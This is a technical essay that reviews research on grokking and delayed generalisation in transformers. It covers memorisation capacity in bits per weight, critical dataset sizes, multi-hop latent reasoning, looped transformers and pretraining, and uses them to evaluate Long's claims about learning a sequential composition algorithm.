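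Slow learning can easily be mistaken for failure, as Manir and Rupa's larger networks show. Manir and Rupa trained five two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds. Three generalised by step 34,000 and a fourth at step 212,000, but the fifth had not generalised by step 400,000. If they had stopped training at step 200,000, they would have counted two failures instead of one.

Settings can matter even more. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network of width 256 with five seeds, and none of them generalised. At the same depth, but with width 512, a higher learning rate and less weight decay, all five did. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it does rule out depth alone as the reason for the failures. Long's finding that full-sequence training never led to the algorithm likewise applies only to the settings and run lengths he tried.

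## How much data it takes

Long guessed that a network would eventually grok the step-by-step algorithm under full-sequence loss if it had enough data. In *training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, he also takes the largest language models as proof that ordinary training on text eventually teaches a model this kind of algorithm. But those models are far bigger than his and were trained on far more data, so they don't show that more data alone would be enough.

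"More data" can mean more distinct examples, more passes over the same examples, or longer sequences:

| What increases | Limit in Long's task | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 46,656 sequences of six elements | More answers to memorise, while the rule stays the same |
| Passes over the same examples | None | More time for slow changes inside the network |
| Length of the sequences | The network's depth, if it works step by step | Six times as many possible sequences per extra element, but a longer chain to learn |

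A network soon runs out of new six-element sequences to train on. With random examples from Long's weighted mix of lengths, it has trained on 95% of the distinct six-element sequences after about 350,000 examples and all of them after about 1.3 million. At 512 examples per step, that is roughly 700 and 2,600 steps.

After that, the network has no unseen inputs of that length left to generalise to. Further passes might still replace the lookup table with an algorithm, for instance because weight decay keeps acting on the weights. But accuracy would be 100% before and after, so the switch would be detectable only by examining the network's mechanism.

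### When the lookup table no longer fits

A full lookup table eventually becomes impossible as sequences get longer. Storing one of six equally likely answers takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits, so the table for six-element sequences takes about 121,000 bits.

Comparing this with what a network can hold requires the network's size and the number of bits per weight. Assuming the usual proportions, Long's main networks have about 885,000 weights (8 × 12 × 96²), not counting those that encode the symbols.

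Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits transformers store per weight by training them on random strings of tokens. Such strings follow no rule, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If guessing gives a token a probability of 1/64 and the trained network gives it 1/2, the network has saved five bits on that token. The total saving rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For eight-layer networks of width 64 and 128 (Long's was 96), the figure was between 3.2 and 3.9, depending on numerical precision.

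At 3.6 bits per weight, Long's networks could hold about 3.2 million bits:

| Length | Possible sequences | Bits for the full table | Share of estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46,656 | 121,000 | 4% |
| 7 | 279,936 | 724,000 | 23% |
| 8 | 1,679,616 | 4,342,000 | 136% |

By this estimate, the table first exceeds the network's capacity at length 8. The estimate is rough because the number of bits per weight depends on what the network stores and how often it trains on it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers stored 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. At either rate, the table would first exceed capacity at length 8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured only about 0.785 bits per weight for random labels in two-layer transformers, which would lower that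 length to 7. Random labels are arguably the better comparison for Long's task, because in both cases the network is given the input and has to store only the answer.

A network too small to memorise the full length-8 table could still avoid working step by step. Counting flips would narrow each answer to three candidates, and memorising which one is correct for every input would take about 2.7 million bits, which would fit in the network. A parallel algorithm would need far fewer bits.

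Network depth is a further problem. Long mentions that seven layers were enough to learn the algorithm reliably for six elements. If each extra element needs one more layer, eight elements need nine layers, one more than his main networks had. Composing the eight elements in pairs would need only three. So although longer sequences make the lookup table harder to store, they also make the step-by-step algorithm harder to fit into the network.

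### Why grokking doesn't depend on a full memory

When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, "at which point 'grokking' begins". Here "grokking" refers to a change between smaller and larger datasets. In the narrow sense, grokking happens during training on one fixed dataset, and filling the network's capacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

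The division experiment of 2022 shows that a network can grok without filling its memory. The network had to fit 4,656 answers, each one of 97 possibilities, which take about 31,000 bits to store. Its 400,000 weights could hold about 1.4 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight, or 314,000 at the lower rate for random labels. Storing the answers would therefore take between 2% and 10% of its capacity.

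A full memory isn't sufficient either, because a network that can't store all its training answers may fail to fit them. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of width 8 on 3,000 pairs for addition modulo 113, more than it could memorise. With some seeds, but not all, it first memorised part of the training set without improving on held-out pairs, then began to improve on both. They call this pattern "progression" rather than grokking, because the network starts to generalise before it has fitted all its training data. The weight norm typically rose during progression but tended to fall in their grokking runs. They suggest that a network with a full memory must learn the rule to lower its training loss any further.

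Even a network with spare capacity may learn the rule without memorising first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* explains this as a race between generalising and memorising. For each network size, the researchers measured how long it took to generalise on modular division and how long it took to fit random labels containing the same amount of information. Small networks generalised sooner than they could have memorised, so they showed no delay. Larger networks memorised faster, and a delay began to appear in all ten seeds at around the size where the two times were equal. This predicted size was systematically too high, typically by enough that the delay appeared at a size about 32% smaller.

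The time to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

T_mem ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f) epochs

The formula gives about 37 epochs at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. Long's six-element table would fill about 17% of his network at 0.785 bits per weight, which gives roughly 80 epochs. With seven elements, the table would need slightly more than the whole network, well outside the tested range of 2% to 51%. These numbers may not carry over to an eight-layer network on another task, but they suggest that memorisation is quick with six elements and could become much slower with seven.

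If memorisation and generalisation are in a race, enough data should also remove the delay. The researchers extrapolated that no network size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168, because generalisation would always come before memorisation. They found five exceptions above that number, but none at 193, 197 or 199. If the same held for Long's task, a network with enough distinct examples would learn a rule early and never grok in the narrow sense.

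### How more examples shorten the delay

Near the smallest dataset that allows a network to generalise, a few extra examples can greatly shorten training. Power and colleagues measured this for compositions of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, where the order of composition matters, as in Long's task. When the training set covered about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median time to generalise. If this means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times as long. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs across a range of dataset sizes, and the time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

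*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines the same effect in addition modulo 113. One-layer transformers trained on 1,000 or 1,500 pairs memorised them but got fewer than half of the held-out pairs right. At the critical data size, the transformers took about 3,500 steps to generalise, though they had memorised the training pairs within about 500. With more pairs, they also generalised in about 500 steps, so the delay disappeared.

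Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest number of examples at which a network reaches its eventual accuracy. In practice, this number depends on how long the network is trained. Varma and colleagues trained a network on only 1,532 pairs, and it reached 100% accuracy only after about 18 million epochs. A threshold measured in a short run is therefore not the same as the size at which the algorithm and memorisation are equally efficient.

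With natural text, the threshold is less sharp. Zhu and colleagues made small transformers grok on film reviews by giving them starting weights ten times the usual size and weak weight decay. One network's accuracy on new reviews stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. As the training set grew, accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%, and beyond the critical size the time to generalise stayed at around 400,000 steps instead of falling. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The researchers chose the starting weights and weight decay to slow generalisation, so the results don't show that language models normally learn this way.

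It's unclear whether larger networks need more or fewer examples. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with modular addition, a transformer of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more examples when trained on film reviews. Film reviews, unlike modular addition, follow no exact rule, and the enlarged starting weights may have held back the bigger networks. The modular addition result is more relevant to Long's task, but it covers only one-layer networks of widths 32 to 64.

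In all the arithmetic experiments, the network also had only one kind of task to learn. When Huang and colleagues mixed modular addition with a task that required pure memorisation, a network had to be about 1,570 times as large to solve held-out sums as it did when trained on addition alone.

This could complicate a test of Long's guess. A network trained under full-sequence loss on a tenth of the six-element sequences can lower its loss by memorising which sequences are in the training set, because some elements now follow others more often than chance. This can save up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per sequence, more than the 2.6 bits available from the answer. Training on 90% of the sequences reduces the possible saving to 0.15 bits, so withholding a small share would stay much closer to Long's original task.

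### When fewer examples are faster

More examples can also slow learning down. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers on a method for aligning two strings of DNA letters. Given two five-letter strings, which allow about a million combinations, the network had to produce a table of 36 scores without an error. It reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest steps with an intermediate dataset size. With the largest datasets, of up to 100,000 examples, it needed more steps to reach high accuracy on both the training and the held-out strings. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown, and the time to generalise levelled off as the dataset grew.

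The network may need part of its training to memorise details. To measure how fast it memorises, So and colleagues attached four random binary digits to each table of scores. The network took longer to learn these digits when it had more examples, even though it had already fitted the much longer tables. The researchers don't know how much memorisation the original task requires.

The other part of their explanation concerns chance patterns in small samples. They studied these in cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the cell. But in a small random sample, a single neighbour will happen to correlate slightly with the result. This correlation may give the network something to start learning from, and it weakens as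 the sample grows.

Two experiments support this. In the first, each training row of 20 cells contained 13 to 15 ones, which made single neighbours informative. Networks trained on large sets of these rows learned Rule 90 in far fewer steps than networks trained on ordinary random rows, even when tested on ordinary rows. In the second, So and colleagues compared two sets of 2,000 examples and removed the accidental single-neighbour patterns from the first update in one of them. Networks took longer on average to fit that set, but this evidence is weaker because the removal also changed other properties of the inputs. Nobody has measured such patterns in the DNA task.

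Long's complete set of sequences has no accidental patterns of this sort, because every answer occurs equally often after every first element. In a random sample of 1,000 six-element sequences, the share of each answer would typically differ from one sixth by about 1.2 percentage points. A network might therefore start learning faster on a sample than on the full set.

In *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026), Liu, Goel and colleagues found a similar advantage with a different cause. They trained networks to tell whether six particular bits out of twenty contained an odd or even number of −1s. A network trained on 16,384 examples succeeded in about 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs needed more than 2,000. Each step used the whole training set, so training on the smaller set took about 99% less computation.

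Their explanation is that random imbalances in a small sample make the output layer's weights grow faster at the start. Larger output weights pass a stronger gradient to the layer below, where the useful features form. The best evidence is that training first on a small set with random labels, which contain no information about the rule, sped up learning as much as training first on correct labels. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much, and sometimes all, of the advantage.

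The advantage also remained when Liu and colleagues balanced the inputs and removed the link between single bits and the answer, so the accidental patterns in Rule 90 can't be the main reason for it here. The advantage grew with deeper networks and harder tasks. They don't expect it everywhere, and it is absent in linear regression, for example. For several tasks, they needed to finish training on a larger dataset to get good generalisation.

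This suggests a simple experiment to try on Long's networks before collecting more data. One could repeat the full-sequence runs with different starting scales for each layer, or train for many passes on a small sample before moving to all the sequences. If either change led the networks to learn the algorithm, a shortage of examples would not have been the obstacle.

### Help from a network that already knows the rule

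A network can also generalise from fewer examples if another network helps to train it. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs until it grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113. They then used distillation to train a new network on the same operations modulo 107. Distillation trains the new network to give the correct answers and to match the probabilities that the first network produces.

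With the teacher, the new network generalised from 20% of the pairs, whether or not weight decay was used, and its weight norm rose throughout. It didn't generalise without the teacher, even after 30,000 epochs. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took the network that had grokked modulo 113 and continued training it on the new modulus. It learned the new task quickly, but without distillation it soon forgot the old one.

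Zhu and colleagues saw grokking without such help on 2,000 pairs modulo 113, or about 16% of the table, and Varma and colleagues saw it on 12%. Singh and colleagues' statement that generalisation from 25% or less of the pairs is impossible without help is therefore too strong as a general claim. The teacher also gives the new network information that isn't in its training examples, so the result doesn't refute the idea of a critical size. It does show that the number of examples a network needs depends on what else it receives. Long's first phase of training may have helped model A in a similar way, by giving it an algorithm before full-sequence training began.

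### Chains of two, three and four facts

The closest test of Long's guess is in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues (2025). They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from random weights on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". That question takes two hops because the network has to find the instructor and then the instructor's teacher. The network had to answer immediately, without first writing the instructor's name. As in Long's failed runs, the loss covered every token.

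The training set always contained all the individual facts, but only some of the questions. The researchers increased the number of questions in large jumps, which gives a range for how many the network needed to get more than 80% of new questions right:

| Relations (such as "teacher") | Hops | Possible questions | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5,000 | – | 4,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
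| 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 40,000 | – | 20,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

With 20 relations, each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by about ten. On four-hop questions, accuracy jumped from 6.3% with a million training questions to 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, although three chain lengths are few for establishing a growth law. Their conclusion agrees with the lower bound that Wang and colleagues proved for a related task. The share of possible questions that the network needed fell, however, from at most 50% for two hops to at most 12.5% for four.

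More passes did not make up for too few distinct questions. Each task had the same number of training steps for every dataset size, so networks with fewer questions trained on each one more often, and they still failed. More questions also led to faster learning. With 400,000 three-hop questions, the network reached 100% by step 5,000, when a network with 200,000 was still at about 10%. But the runs lasted only 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the hardest task, so some of the failed networks might have grokked much later.

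To find out why longer chains need so much data, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The base amount of 20,000 questions was then enough. They conclude that the number of possible combinations matters more than the number of facts in the chain. But a network could store two fixed hops as one, so the experiment also shortened the chain the network had to work out.

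Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the amount of data needed. When the researchers started the network on two-hop questions and then added three-hop and four-hop questions in turn, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. The number of three-hop questions needed for the three-hop task fell from 200,000 to 40,000. These figures don't count the easier questions, so the total reduction was somewhat smaller. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped only a little.

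The network that learned four hops worked through them in order. Probes identified all the intermediate people from the activations at the last token before the answer. Yao and colleagues then replaced those activations with ones from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. So a transformer can learn a sequential algorithm under full-sequence loss if it has enough distinct examples.

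This supports Long's guess in general, but two features of this task make the guess easier to satisfy than in Long's task. First, the facts are arbitrary, so the network has no equivalent of counting flips. Second, the question names the starting person after all the relations, so the network can't begin the chain until it reaches that name. It then does the work at a position where it only has to predict the answer, whereas in Long's task the intermediate states appeared at tokens where the network also had to predict a random element.

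Yao and colleagues' network also had to predict the random relations in its questions, so noise from unpredictable tokens doesn't always prevent a network from learning a sequential algorithm. The conflict over where to store intermediate states could still be a cause of Long's failures. One could test this by rewriting Yao and colleagues' questions with the person first, as in "Start with Jennifer, then take her instructor, then that person's teacher". The network could then store each intermediate person at a token where it must also predict the next relation. If it needed many more questions to learn the same chains, the conflict would be a likely reason for Long's failures.

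## Which examples and which architectures favour the algorithm

Extra examples favour an algorithm when they increase the capacity a network needs to memorise the data but barely change the capacity it needs for the algorithm. Whether they do this depends on the mix of examples. The network's design also matters, because a standard transformer has to learn a separate copy of a step for each layer that performs it.

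### Two-step facts and one-step facts

Long took the idea for his weighted mix of lengths from Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of two kinds. One-step facts are like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". A two-step fact combines them into "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and the network has to give the year without first naming Michelle.

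The main dataset had 2,000 entities (the equivalents of Barack, Michelle and 1964) with 20 one-step facts each, or 40,000 in total. The network trained on all of these, but the researchers kept 5% of them out of the two-step training facts. They combined the other 38,000 into two-step facts, trained the network on some of these and tested it on the rest.

With 7.2 two-step facts for every one-step fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out two-step facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, and it approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. With a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on held-out facts before it had finished fitting the training data.

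Wang and colleagues explain the effect with the theory of circuit efficiency. A memorising network stores every fact of both kinds. The algorithm stores each one-step fact at most twice, once for use in the first step and once for use in the second. With A one-step facts and φ two-step facts for each of them, memorising takes A(1 + φ) entries and the algorithm takes at most 2A. The comparison is therefore (1 + φ)/2, whatever the value of A:

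| Ratio φ | Two-step facts in training | Share of all possible two-step facts | Entries for memorising, per entry for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 4.1 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 6.8 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 95% | 9.5 |

The researchers tested the effect of dataset size separately by keeping the ratio at 9 and raising the number of entities from 2,000 to 10,000. The network still needed about the same number of passes over the data to generalise. They conclude that when a network generalises depends on a critical data distribution rather than a critical dataset size.

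This corrects the idea of a critical size but doesn't overturn it. In modular addition, new pairs add only to what the network must store if it memorises, but in a world of facts, every new entity also gives the algorithm more to store. In both cases, the number of examples for each item the algorithm needs is what matters, and this depends only on the size of the dataset when the rule is fixed, as it is in Long's task. Yao and colleagues also kept the facts the same while increasing the number of questions.

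The experiment has two limits. A pass over five times as much data takes five times as many training steps, so the larger datasets did take longer when measured in steps. Because every entity had 20 facts, a fixed ratio also fixed the share of possible combinations in the training set. With 40 facts per entity, a ratio of 9 would cover about 24% of the combinations instead of 47%, and comparing the two cases would show whether the ratio or the share matters.

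By the same count, Long's task should strongly favour the algorithm, since memorising takes 259 times as many entries even when the algorithm uses five copies of the 36-entry table. So a low ratio is unlikely to be why his networks memorised. However, the count leaves out the parts of the network that find results and pass them on, which are negligible beside 40,000 facts but perhaps not beside 36 table entries.

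### How the second step forms

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and swapped internal states between inputs to see how the trained network works. The layers up to the fifth find the intermediate entity, Michelle, and hold it at the position of the first relation, "wife". The later layers combine it with the second relation to get the year.

The logit lens could identify the intermediate entity at layer 5 while the network still relied on memorised answers, but swapping in another entity at that point in training hardly changed the output. The entity's influence on the answer grew during grokking, so the network seems to have learned the first step early and the second later. More weight decay made this happen sooner, as the theory of circuit efficiency predicts.

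The format of the questions probably helped. A two-step question begins like a one-step question, with an entity and a relation, so training on one-step facts puts the intermediate entity at the position where a two-step question needs it. In Long's format, the answer to a short sequence appears at the token that prompts the answer, but in a longer sequence the same result has to appear at an operator token. The network can therefore learn the step from short sequences, but not where to put its result in longer ones.

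One could test this in Long's answer-only phase by having the operator token also serve as the prompt. The sequence r1 · s0 · would then train the network to produce s1 at the second operator, where the network needs it for r1 · s0 · r2.

### Facts that never appeared in a chain

After 2 million training steps, the network could recall each of the one-step facts that the researchers had set aside, but its accuracy at combining them was still zero. Wang and colleagues think the upper layers held copies of only those facts that had served as the second step of a combination in training. A set-aside fact would be stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the network has found the intermediate entity.

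Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, checked this by using set-aside facts in only one of the two steps:

| Fact used in the first step | Fact used in the second step | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined in training | Combined in training | Perfect accuracy after a delay |
| Set aside | Combined in training | Improved later still |
| Combined in training | Set aside | Near chance |
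| Set aside | Set aside | Near chance |

So only the second step was an obstacle. On one-step questions, the answer was already present at layer 5. The upper layers had learned to pass an answer on rather than look one up, so a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's output from layer 5 almost perfectly.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an attempt to repair the network. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-step examples.

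Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare entities, for instance to decide which of two people is older. After a long delay, the networks could compare even people whose ages had never appeared in a comparison. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once and the upper layers only have to compare them. This parallel solution needs only one copy of the facts, instead of the two that the sequential solution needs.

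For the same reason, a standard transformer may tend to compose in pairs in Long's task, since this takes fewer copies of the table than the step-by-step algorithm.

### What short sequences add

When all the training examples are long, a half-learned chain earns almost no credit. Short examples change this because they reward each step as soon as the network can do it. The table gives the share of training examples that a network can work out completely if it can do only the first few compositions. It assumes that Long's lengths count elements:

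| Compositions the network can do | Length six only | Long's weighting | Equal shares of all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Either mix replaces the single jump at the end with a series of smaller steps, which is also why the curriculum theorem for hidden permutations needs short chains.

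Long's weighting is a compromise between short and long sequences. The network needs short sequences to learn a single step, but it can also memorise them, since there are only 36 with two elements and 216 with three. Long sequences make memorising harder. Equal shares would give stronger early rewards for each composition, but would also let the network earn half of the available credit from tables of at most 216 entries. Long doesn't report a comparison between different weightings, so we don't know whether his is near the best.

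A standard transformer also benefits less from short sequences than the staircase suggests, because each later layer still has to learn its own copy of the table from longer sequences. The model failed on the set-aside facts for much the same reason.

### One set of weights for every step

A Universal Transformer avoids the copies by using the same weights in every layer, which is equivalent to running a single layer repeatedly on its own output. Such networks are now usually called looped or recurrent-depth transformers, and some loop a block of several layers. Because the layers share weights, whatever the network learns about composing two symmetries is available at every depth, so the step-by-step algorithm needs only one copy of the table. Each six-element sequence also trains that copy several times.

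Long's networks with shared weights usually learned the sequential algorithm under answer-only loss. But sharing also reduces the number of weights. If his looped network was as wide as his standard ones, it had about 111,000 weights instead of 885,000. At the storage rate measured for random labels, about 0.785 bits per weight, it could store about 87,000 bits, less than the 121,000 that the six-element lookup table takes. It may have learned the algorithm partly because it could not store the table.

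Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ruled out this explanation for two-step facts. They repeated the experiment on set-aside facts with a block of four layers, which they ran once, twice, four or eight times without changing the number of weights. The network that ran the block once failed completely on the set-aside facts. Running it twice led to success after about 7,000 passes over the data, and running it four times cut this to about 2,000. A standard network with eight separate layers also failed, though it does as much computation as the four-layer block run twice. Neither the number of weights nor the amount of computation can explain these results, so the success came from reusing the weights.

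The looped networks grokked in three stages. They first memorised the training set, then learned to combine familiar facts in new ways, and only much later combined the facts that had never appeared in a chain. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen the same late success in a network whose upper and lower halves shared weights. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of sharing fixed all four of their test cases.

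Kohli and colleagues then trained looped networks on longer chains, adding one step at a time. One network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts. After that it learned chains of up to 19 very quickly, and it passed 90% accuracy on each of the next three lengths within 8,000 further training steps. Each length had only 15,000 training questions, while about 2 × 10²¹ different 19-step questions are possible. The network had evidently learned a step that it could reuse.

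Standard transformers behaved very differently in experiments by Yao and colleagues, though the order of training differed too. Each extra fact in the chain multiplied the number of questions they needed by about ten.

### Where looped transformers fail

Long's networks failed when trained with full-sequence loss, and none of these results test that condition. Kohli and colleagues scored only the final answer, and Long's looped networks also did not learn the sequential algorithm under full-sequence loss. Sharing weights means the network doesn't have to learn separate copies of the same step, but storing an intermediate state at a position still conflicts with predicting a random token there.

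A looped network can handle chains longer than those in its training if it runs more loops, but only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on chains of up to 12 steps. Those that looped six times in training handled up to 14 steps in testing, and those that looped eight times handled 19. With too many loops, the networks gave the correct answer a lower probability and eventually stopped producing it, which researchers call overthinking. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline.

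Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked for the causes inside two kinds of looped transformer, trained on chains of up to 11 steps. Both work step by step but organise the steps differently. One keeps the current intermediate state at a fixed position and fetches the next relation on each loop, while the other passes the intermediate state along the sequence from one position to the next.

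In the second kind, the network could lose the ability to use a correct intermediate state. After further loops, a particular entity could still be read correctly with the logit lens 96.9% of the time, but the average score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed pattern to the network's internal numbers raised the score to 0.698. The pattern seems to mark a result as fresh. Reading a correct intermediate state with the logit lens therefore doesn't establish that the network can still use it.

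In the first kind, the stored state deteriorated on long inputs. On chains in inputs of length 30, the network got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored state before each of these steps with the state from a shorter version of the same input, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network could still do the steps, but the intermediate results it was using were damaged.

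Errors then accumulate, because neither kind of network showed much ability to correct itself. If each step fails 1% of the time and no error is corrected, 82% of 20-step chains are correct but only 37% of 100-step chains are. The failure rate also rose with depth in these networks, so their accuracy fell faster than in this example. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several proposed remedies, including making the update depend on the loop number, but that gives up some of the simplicity that made sharing attractive.

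A loop also doesn't force a network to track every intermediate state. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies the current number by a given factor, adds 1 and keeps the remainder modulo 50. If a later factor is 10, the numbers 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network doesn't need to distinguish them. Some networks answered long chains of such steps correctly although most of the early intermediate numbers were barely detectable. This shortcut is impossible in Long's task, because two different symmetries followed by the same elements always give different results. A network can still compose elements in pairs, and with shared weights this also needs only one copy of the table.

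### Delayed generalisation in language models

Long remarks that the largest language models prove the algorithm will eventually appear. The remark concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The model usually trains on each passage only about once, so unlike the networks in the small experiments, it has no fixed training set to fit first.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a similar delay at ten points in the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained the model to follow instructions, then gave it standard tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

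The model as a whole did not grok. The researchers grouped the passages by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when it began to answer them reliably, then matched groups with similar content. Within the matched groups, test accuracy jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later.

This is weak evidence of grokking. Questions chosen because the model began to get them right at a certain point will show a jump at that point, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it, in which case a low loss is itself a sign of generalisation. The change in the model's internal routing, meaning which of its sub-networks process a given passage, is more informative. Routing became more similar across passages after the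 loss had levelled off, so the model was still reorganising itself.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies delayed generalisation in grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. Neither grammar tests nor the scores Li and colleagues used can show whether a model's layers carry out a sequential algorithm.

### Steps in text and steps in layers

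A language model can answer r0 · r1 · s0 · s2 by first writing that r0 · r1 is r1 and that r1 · s0 is s1. It then doesn't need the algorithm in its layers, because the whole network runs again for each token and each run can read the earlier results from the text. No single run has to do more than one composition, so even a shallow network can work through a long chain. Success with written reasoning is therefore not evidence for Long's claim, and the relevant test is whether a model can answer without writing intermediate results.

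The published results on that test are mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models given further training on invented facts, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two of those facts without writing the intermediate step. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because real facts appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as the second step of a chain. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and facts learned in a short extra phase of training may behave differently from those learned in pretraining.

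Models can also answer questions about real facts correctly by using shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may answer "the United States" only because her name often appears near that country's. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. Even without such a shortcut, the order in which a model handles the steps is uncertain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that successive layers of a large model handle successive steps.

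Models may also struggle to learn unwritten steps from ordinary text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained small language models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then tested them on questions like "When was X's closest friend born?" For some of the people, the pretraining text also contained two-step facts.

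| Two-step facts in pretraining (GPT-2) | Accuracy, people with such facts | Accuracy, people without |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Both, in sentences and in a database-like notation | 76% | 1% |

Sentences that spelled out the intermediate step did not help by themselves, so text full of careful explanations might teach a model to write steps out without teaching it to do them silently. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2% for every model. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if it has seen that person in combined facts during pretraining. The evidence supports this for standard transformers of this size, but the looped networks that combined set-aside facts show that it isn't a general requirement.

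Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and their developers also train them after pretraining, often specifically to reason. If a frontier model composed six symmetries correctly without writing out any steps, we still wouldn't know which phase of training was responsible or whether the model had used a sequential or a parallel algorithm. Testing Long's remark would require a large model whose weights and pretraining checkpoints are public. One could ask each checkpoint for compositions with a single-token answer, then swap internal states between inputs to find out whether the intermediate results appear in order and affect the answer.
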